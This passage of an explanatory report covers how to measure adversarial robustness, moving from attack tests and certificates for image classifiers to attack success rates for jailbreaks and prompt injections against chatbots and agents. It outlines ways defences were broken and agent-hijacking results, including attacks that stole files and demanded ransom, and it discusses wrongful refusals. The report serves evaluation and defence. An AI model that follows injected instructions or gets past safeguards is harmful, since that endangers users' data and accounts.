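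- The shifted result comes from a single new site or condition. In the experiment with repainted birds, the ordinary classifier's accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 88.5% over the 25 pairs of styles. A developer who had tested only one pair could have reported almost anything in that range, and a larger test set for that pair would not have helped.

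## Measuring a classifier's resistance to attack

A developer can estimate a classifier's accuracy at a new hospital by testing it on a sample of the hospital's slides. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on every change in the perturbation set. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) explains that calculating it exactly is intractable in general. Developers therefore attack the classifier and count how often it fails.

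An attack that finds a change causing an error shows that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, but an attack that finds nothing may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack is weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

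### Upper and lower bounds

An attack test gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might find more failures. A certificate, a proof that no change in the perturbation set can alter a prediction, gives a lower bound. The table shows both bounds for 1,000 test images, with invented figures.

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong with no attack | 100 |
| Right until an attack succeeds | 350 |
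| Right, no attack succeeds, but no proof | 150 |
| Right, with a proof | 400 |

Clean accuracy is 90%, and robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound and a better proof could raise the lower one, but neither bound can cross the true value. The comparison only works if both bounds are for the same classifier and the same perturbation set. Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds on their leaderboard, because certificates often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, especially for networks not trained for certification.

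When a developer runs several attacks, the upper bound on robust accuracy also depends on how the developer combines their results. If a classifier gets 100 images right, one attack might fool it on 30 of them and another on a different 30. Either attack alone gives an upper bound of 70%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60 images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends counting an image as a failure if any attack fools the classifier on it. The paper adds that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result.

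### Gradient masking

The strongest attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss, as PGD does. If a classifier's gradient is zero or misleading, the attack fails, even when many small changes to the input would cause an error. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a weak defence look strong.

PGD can fail because of arithmetic alone. Suppose a classifier gives two classes scores that differ by 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for the first class. Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but it raises the difference to 200 and lowers the probability of the second class to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also zero and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this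 problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Nearly every entry in its gradient was zero, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough for PGD to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the design of a defence can spoil the gradient, and give an attack for each:

- A component may have no usable gradient, such as a filter that rounds colour values. The attacker runs the defence as normal but replaces that component with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the filter barely changes the image, the attacker can simply calculate as if it were absent.
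- The defence may alter the image or the network at random, so that one gradient says little about the next run. The attacker averages the gradients from many runs.
- The defence may process the image through a long loop of calculations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

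### The re-evaluations of 2018 to 2020

Athalye and colleagues applied these attacks to the nine defences from the 2018 conference that Wong recalls in his lecture notes. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's inventors had set. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The datasets and limits differ, and the figures leave out the adversarial training that some inventors proposed combining with their defence. The remaining two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47%, consistent with their claims.

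A year later, Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist based on the lessons of such failures. Its main requirement is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs against the particular defence. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because their inventors tuned them to earlier defences. The tester should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A developer may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each image, but only if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

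Developers who follow the checklist also release their code and trained models, report clean accuracy, and attack a version of the model without the defence. If the attack fails on that version too, the attack is probably faulty. Carlini and colleagues warn against using the checklist to decide whether a defence is good, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences they knew of did not satisfy them all.

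By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Most added no robustness. The attacks used only well-known techniques that were available to the original testers. Those testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

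One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps its largest outputs (a tenth of them in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is valid only very close to the image. The defence's inventors claimed a robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when it was combined with adversarial training. They had tested it with gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, in which the tester finds damaging changes for a similar network and tries them on the target. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed robust accuracy of 50% or lower.

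Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step. After 100 steps, the network's accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have kept accuracy far higher, so the extra defence had made the network weaker.

Another of the thirteen defences is designed to detect attacks by adding random noise to an image and rejecting the image if its class scores respond unusually. Its inventors claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Their tests included an attack that averages over the noise, but that attack still pushed the classifier towards abnormally high confidence, which the detector picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for changes that gave an image the same class scores as an ordinary photograph from another class. The detector caught at most 17% of these. When they also averaged over the noise,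 the classifier was wrong every time and the detector caught none of the attacks.

### Sanity checks

Testers can find some flaws in an attack test by comparing attacks of different strength. An attacker with more freedom, information or time should do at least as well as one with less. If the stronger attacker does worse, the attack is at fault, and the reported robust accuracy is probably too high. The checks in the table come from Athalye et al. and Carlini et al.

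| What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Attacks with many steps beat attacks with one | The longer search is stuck or contains an error; smaller steps may help |
| Success rises as the size limit ε rises | The search is flawed, because a larger limit still permits every smaller change |
| Success reaches 100% with no size limit | The tester is applying the attack incorrectly |
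| Attacks that use gradients beat attacks that don't | The defence is masking its gradients |
| Random changes don't fool the classifier where gradient attacks fail | The gradient attack is missing changes that exist |
| Doubling the number of steps doesn't raise success | The search stopped too early |

A graph of accuracy against ε lets readers make several of these checks themselves. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any digit into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet the original evaluation of another of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier, included attacks with a limit of 0.5 that failed to reduce accuracy to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues took this as evidence that the attacks were inadequate.

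The same defence shows why tests of randomised classifiers should state the number of attempts. A few thousand random changes per image brought its accuracy on MNIST below 50%, mostly because the classifier's answers varied so much that it got even an unaltered test image wrong 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier made an error. If each attempt had a 5% chance of error, 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one.

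Passing the checks does not prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test for masked gradients, even though gradients can be masked without any of the signs appearing. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, found no clear red flags in the original evaluation of the noise-based detector.

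### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Hand-made attacks take time and skill, and two testers may get different results. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point so far.
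2. The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and relies on up to 5,000 queries to the classifier.

The loss in the second attack avoids the scaling problem described earlier. While the classifier still gets the image right, the loss is

−(z₁ − zₜ) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

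where zₜ is the score of the wrong class that the attack is aiming at, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. With scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0 and the second class as the target, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/500, which is the same, so inflated scores can't hide the gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

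RobustBench, the leaderboard behind the scores given earlier, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The leaderboard fixes the dataset, the type of change, the value of ε and the attacks, and its maintainers run the evaluation themselves. Its entries can therefore be compared with each other, which is usually not true of figures from separate papers. To keep the results reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that generally have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation loop for every image. A developer whose product has any of these features needs more than an AutoAttack score to support a claim of robustness.

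Even for eligible models, a fixed set of attacks can miss failures. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered one model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points after the gradient attacks had finished, which is a sign of gradient masking. They ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from AutoAttack's final figure of 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now flags doubtful cases, and the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found with another attack.

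*Auto-ART* cites later work with similar findings. Guo and colleagues devised an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that TRADES can mask gradients under certain combinations of β, batch size and learning rate. Kassis and colleagues studied diffusion-based purification, in which an image generator cleans each image before classification. Its apparent robustness collapsed once they calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough random runs. A developer should therefore treat an AutoAttack score as a starting point and add at least one attack designed for the defence in question. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate this step.

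### Naming the tool and its version

Two testers can also get different results from the same attack because they use different software. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It gave every implementation the same limit on calls to the model, counting both predictions and gradient calculations, and kept the best result from each search, whereas many programs return the last one.

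Their score, *optimality*, covers all sizes of change at once. For each attack, they plot robust accuracy against ε and measure the area A under the curve. A stronger attack lowers accuracy sooner and leaves a smaller area. They then build a reference curve by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. The score is

optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

where A* is the area under the reference curve, and B is the area there would be if accuracy never fell below its clean level. If B is 10, A* is 4 and A is 7, optimality is 3/6, or 50%. A score of 100% means that an attack matched the reference on every image. It doesn't mean that the attack found the smallest possible changes, because all the attacks may have missed them.

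Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% for optimality on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), another widely available library. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. The gap in optimality doesn't convert directly into percentage points of robust accuracy at 8/255, but a developer who used the weaker version could easily have overstated a model's robust accuracy. The first AttackBench paper also identifies five programming errors, some of which stopped attacks from running properly.

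The software used to test robustness may also stop being maintained. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 21 January 2026, five were active, one was archived, and 22 were inactive, meaning nobody had changed the main version of the code in the previous 180 days. Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was active. CleverHans, a library for adversarial testing, had more than 6,400 stars from users but was inactive. The researchers estimate that half of such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years.

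A tool that is no longer maintained can still work well, and a stable version makes it easier to repeat an old test. But the tool may lack recent attacks or fail with newer machine learning software. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the tool's repository, exact version and maintenance status, along with the versions of the software it depends on. A report should therefore name the library, its version and the attack settings, such as 100 steps and five restarts, rather than just say "We tested with APGD."

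### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it covers every change in a set, including changes no one has thought of. Exact methods can decide whether a damaging change exists, but as of 2019 they worked only for moderately sized networks. Conservative methods either prove that a prediction is safe or give no answer. Randomised smoothing is a conservative method that works with a network of any size. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a larger safe radius than earlier papers had.

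Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing network. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the top class with probability p, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change smaller than

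R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The radius limits the ℓ₂ size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could use up a radius of 0.64 by changing one colour value by 163 out of 255, or 100 values by about 16 each.

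This formula assumes that a single runner-up class gets all the remaining probability. If the tester knows that no other class has a probability above q, the radius grows to (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With q = 0.05 in the same example, the radius is 0.73.

The proof works because changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the network's answers can't change much. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible network has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the shift. For that network, a shift of size d lowers the probability of the top class from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where another class can win. The proof assumes nothing about the network, and nobody can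 certify a larger radius without further information.

In practice, the tester has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. If the classifier assigns the top class to 900 of 1,000 copies, p is at least 0.88 with 95% confidence, and the certified radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.6. Even if all 1,000 agree, the lower bound on p is 0.997, which limits the radius to 1.37. Because p is estimated from a sample, a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and a report should state the confidence level and the number of copies as well as σ.

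Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right and for which the certified radius is at least a stated size. Cohen and colleagues give these results for ImageNet, using the best value of σ for each radius:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, and 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

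More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise, so clean accuracy falls as σ rises.

### What a certificate omits

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A smoothed classifier may classify a malignant mole as harmless with a large certified radius. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but a developer who reports the average radius over all images would include such errors.

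The proof also applies only to the images that the tester certified. Carlini and colleagues regard this as a key limitation, because users care about new images. A certified accuracy of 49% on a test set is good evidence about new images from the same source, subject to sampling error, but it doesn't guarantee the result for any one of them. It is weaker evidence about images from a new hospital or camera.

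An ℓ₂ radius can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 that most attack tests on CIFAR-10 use, because the two measure the size of a change differently. An attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 makes a change with an ℓ₂ size of 1.74, well outside a certified radius of 0.64. That radius covers every possible attack only up to an ℓ∞ limit of just under 3/255.

Attackers can also look for changes that no certificate covers. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes the "Shadow Attack", which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break certified defences. If a proof is valid and its software is correct, such an attack can succeed only with a change outside the certificate's limits, such as one that is large by the ℓ₂ measure but still looks harmless to a person.

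Verification software can also contain errors. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark by He and colleagues that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. A developer can catch some errors by attacking the certified images, since a successful attack within the certified radius would indicate either an error or, with randomised smoothing, unlucky sampling.

Finally, the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which runs the network on hundreds of noisy copies of every image. This takes a lot of computation, so a developer may be tempted to release a product that runs the network once on the original image. That product has no certificate, even though the developer certified a classifier built from the same network.

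## Measuring attack success against language models and agents

Someone testing an image classifier can fix the perturbation set in advance, such as every change of at most 8/255, and then search it for failures. Chatbots and agents have no such set, so their developers instead report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, that succeed. The ASR depends on who attacked the system, what they tried to make it do, how many attempts they had and how the tester judged success.

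### Why there is no fixed perturbation set

Researchers limit how much an attack can change an image so that the correct answer stays the same. Swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog changes a classifier's output, but it isn't an interesting attack because the correct answer changes too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this reasoning doesn't apply to language models. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the user types, so an attack doesn't have to resemble any original text and may be of any length, including a long conversation.

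Researchers could artificially limit attacks, for example by allowing only additions of a fixed length, but Rando and colleagues note that the field has mostly preferred to study realistic attackers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a neighbourhood of permitted changes around a prompt, but its definitions also require the tester to specify a family of admissible attacks. The result holds only for that family, and real attackers can use attacks outside it.

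Robust accuracy has one true value for a given classifier and perturbation set, but an attack success rate (ASR) is undefined until the tester has fixed the attacker, the scenarios, the number of attempts and the criterion for success.

The two main kinds of attack differ in how easy that last choice is. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker wants the model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so testers can disagree about whether a jailbreak worked. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker wants the model to take an unauthorised action or reveal private information. Testers can often check whether this happened, for example by seeing whether the agent sent an email. Prompt injections can be *indirect*, like the ones Google tested on Gemini, or *direct*, when the attacker interacts with the model.

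The choice of scenarios can greatly change the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a language model released that November, describes two tests of whether the model refuses malicious coding requests. The model refused all 150 requests in the older test, but 77.8% of attempts in the newer one, which ran each of 49 prompts ten times.

### Attempts and scenarios

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to the name "attack success rate" because the figure usually measures the share of *goals* an attacker achieves, such as the share of harmful requests that eventually get an answer. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds 30 times. That is 3% of attempts, but the share of goals achieved could be anywhere from 3%, if all the successes fall on three goals, to 30%, if each falls on a different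 goal.

Readers can easily confuse the share of attacks that succeed with the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeds. When Anthropic tested its browser agent, it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each web environment and reported a success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the latest safeguards. That figure is a share of the individual attacks the model encountered, not the chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts. Anthropic's sample sizes ranged from about 2,200 to 3,200 attacks. If there were 25 environments and 2,500 attacks, 1.4% would be 35 successes. Those could all come from one environment or be spread across all 25, so the attacker could have succeeded in anywhere from 4% to 100% of the environments.

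### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the single-attempt rate is also 1% if attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. An attacker with 100 attempts then still succeeds in only 1% of scenarios. If a developer reports only the single-attempt rate, readers can't tell which case applies.

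Results for Opus 4.5 fall between these extremes. Gray Swan, a security company, tested the model with prompt injections at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, gives the values from Anthropic's chart. The table compares these values with two simple models of the risk.

| Attempts | Measured | Every scenario equally risky | 63% of scenarios at 7.5% per attempt, the rest at zero |
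|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

If every scenario were equally risky, 100 attempts would almost always produce a success. The measured rate is far lower, so the risk must be concentrated in some scenarios. Attempts that closely resemble each other would have a similar effect, because they tend to fail together. The last column fits the data well, but three measurements can't show that it is right, or that the other 37% of scenarios are safe. If each attempt in those scenarios had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the overall rate would rise by less than half a percentage point at 100 attempts, but would reach about 86% at 10,000.

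The number of attempts also affects how large one model's lead over another looks. On the same chart, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an attack success rate of 12.5% at one attempt and 92.0% at 100. These rates were 2.7 times Opus 4.5's at one attempt but only 1.5 times at 100.

Gray Swan chose attacks that expert testers had developed in a public contest and that had worked on several models, so these success rates are not those of ordinary attackers. Anthropic's system card has two versions of the benchmark. One contains only indirect injections, and the other adds direct injections and jailbreaks and had higher success rates. The chart's title, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", doesn't make clear which version the chart shows.

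### Errors in judging success

Testers often have thousands of responses to classify, so they use an automated judge. It may be a list of refusal phrases or, more often now, another language model. If a share α of attacks really succeeds, the judge will on average report

detection rate × α + false-alarm rate × (1 − α)

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and the judge detects 90% of the successes but also flags 3% of the failures. The reported rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.74%, and more than three in five of the reported successes are false. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true rate as (4.74% − 3%) / (90% − 3%) = 2%. But when attacks rarely succeed, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. If the tester mistakenly believed that rate was 4%, the corrected success rate would be about 0.9%.

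False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes. If its errors are independent and an attacker makes 50 attempts at each goal without succeeding, the judge will report success on 39.5% of the goals. A developer who has checked a judge on single responses therefore needs to check it again on the full procedure, including repeated attempts.

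A judge can make one of two equally vulnerable systems look safer, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. The measured success rate is nevertheless 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successes on the first system with 16% false alarms, and 90% on the second with 30% false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case, in which an earlier team's judges often misclassified one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful compliance but rarely did so with other models.

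A defence can also happen to work much like the judge. Rando and colleagues describe an output filter of this kind, which removes the responses that the judge would have flagged. The defence then scores almost perfectly, even if harmful responses that the judge misses still get through.

Researchers can measure attacks on agents more directly, because a program can check whether the agent took the malicious action. But realistic test environments are expensive to build, so many researchers use simulated ones with a language model as the judge. For its browser test, Anthropic used its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, which it says misses almost no successful attacks but may count some failed attacks as successes. Anthropic calls this conservative, since the errors make its models look worse. But when the reported attack success rate is as low as 1.4%, these errors could account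 for much of it, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison of two attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*). To define the quantity, the tester must state what counts as success, which population of goals the test represents, and what the attacker can know and do.

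One published comparison fails the condition of coherence. The researchers who introduced a new jailbreak method reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established method. They generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and used a scoring model to choose the most promising, but generated only one with the established method. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the new method could have scored higher even if its individual responses were no more likely to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years in one group and three years in the other.

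Researchers took 160 requests from another study and sent each one to Llama 2 fifty times without any jailbreak, to see how much repetition alone can achieve. On 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some sophisticated attacks do little better than repeating the request. A developer who reports an attack's success over many attempts should therefore also report the success rate of the unmodified request over the same number of attempts.

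Those 160 requests also illustrate a failure of validity, because many aren't harmful. One asks how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. The original study reported that jailbreaks in its category of political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two clearly wouldn't. A high ASR on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

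The same conditions apply when comparing successive models from one company. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. That figure comes from a different benchmark than the 33.6% for Opus 4.5, so the two can't be compared.

### How evaluation choices change a ranking

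Nguyen and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and assessed the results with three judges. The first judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which gave refusals a score of zero and scored other answers on how specific and convincing they were. The table shows average success rates over the three models for four of the methods and for all eight.

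| Jailbreak method | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The method based on less widely used languages ranks first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses it drew from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm. No judge was consistently stricter than the others, since the trained classifier counted no successes for DeepInception and Qwen3-30B counted 56 out of 150.

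The number of attempts could also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, a method that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per goal, while DeepInception scored 32% with one. When both had at most five responses, the rewriting method fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also limited the rewriting method to one search instead of up to five separate ones, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

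In another experiment, they sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% according to all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% according to the list of refusal phrases, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to Qwen3-30B. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Many of the extra "successes" were incoherent text, but the model seems to have given harmful answers to a large share of the requests it had refused the first time.

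Two of the study's three models date from 2023. Nobody has checked how accurately Qwen3-30B judges these responses, and some of the attacks also used it to guide their search. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and claim no statistical significance. The study is therefore good evidence that evaluation choices can reverse a ranking, but poor evidence about which attack is best or how current products would perform.

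### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed collection of attacks takes little compute to run and gives every model the same test. But developers can train on the attacks or patch the system against them, and the system can still be vulnerable to new attacks that real attackers find. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5, described above, showed this difference between old and new attacks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured the gap for agents. Its January 2025 *Technical Blog* covers agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messages and banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data the agent needs contain malicious instructions.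 The tested agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. In the final test, on the remaining tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so attackers may not need detailed knowledge of the product they target.

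CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% within 25 attempts. If every task had been equally easy, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The tasks also differed in severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The agent rarely completed the data theft, but one success could do more damage than many harmless emails. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task's success rate as well as the average.

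More recent models are also vulnerable to human attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. A fixed set of attacks developed against less robust models can therefore make a more robust model look safer than it is.

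Anthropic's system card also cites an October 2025 paper in which Nasr and colleagues found that stronger, adaptive attacks could bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

The results of adaptive tests depend on the attackers' skill, time and tools, so two companies that each report an adaptive ASR may have tested against very different attackers. Automated attackers are easier to standardise, but Rando and colleagues argue that people still find better attacks, and Anthropic says the same of its own testers. An ASR from an automated attacker is therefore best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve in those scenarios. Fixed attacks remain useful for comparing versions of a model and for catching old weaknesses that return.

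### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so developers should also report how the model handles harmless requests that look suspicious. Anthropic did this in its newer coding test, which used 61 prompts that were harmless or had both good and bad uses, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, alongside the 49 malicious ones. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, with and without extra instructions that told the model to watch for malicious use.

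| Model | Malicious, refused | Harmless or dual-use, completed | Malicious, refused (extra instructions) | Harmless or dual-use, completed (extra instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 93.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% | 84.9% | 96.7% | 86.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.1% | 96.6% | 95.1% | 98.2% |

Haiku 4.5 refused a larger share of malicious prompts than Sonnet 4.5 in both conditions. But it also completed about 12 percentage points fewer of the acceptable requests, so the difference may partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse requests in general. The extra instructions raised both the refusal rate on malicious prompts and the completion rate on acceptable ones for all three models, which shows that a safeguard doesn't always make a product less useful.

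Small rates of wrongful refusal matter because harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter blocks 95% of attacks and 2% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it will block 950 attacks and 19,980 harmless requests, or about 21 harmless requests for every attack it blocks.

For agents, the equivalent measure is how often they complete the user's task, both with and without an attack. An agent that stops work whenever it sees a suspicious email will resist hijacking, but anyone who can email the user can then stop the agent from working. An agent that rarely reaches the malicious page also looks robust if the tester divides successful attacks by all planned attacks. Anthropic avoids this problem in its browser test by counting only the attacks that each model encountered.

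### With and without safeguards

A test with the safeguards switched off measures the model's own resistance. This matters to customers who build their own products on the model without the developer's filters, and it shows what happens when an attack gets past them. A test with the safeguards on measures the product that users receive. Anthropic's browser test reports both, as shares of the attacks that each model encountered:

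| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

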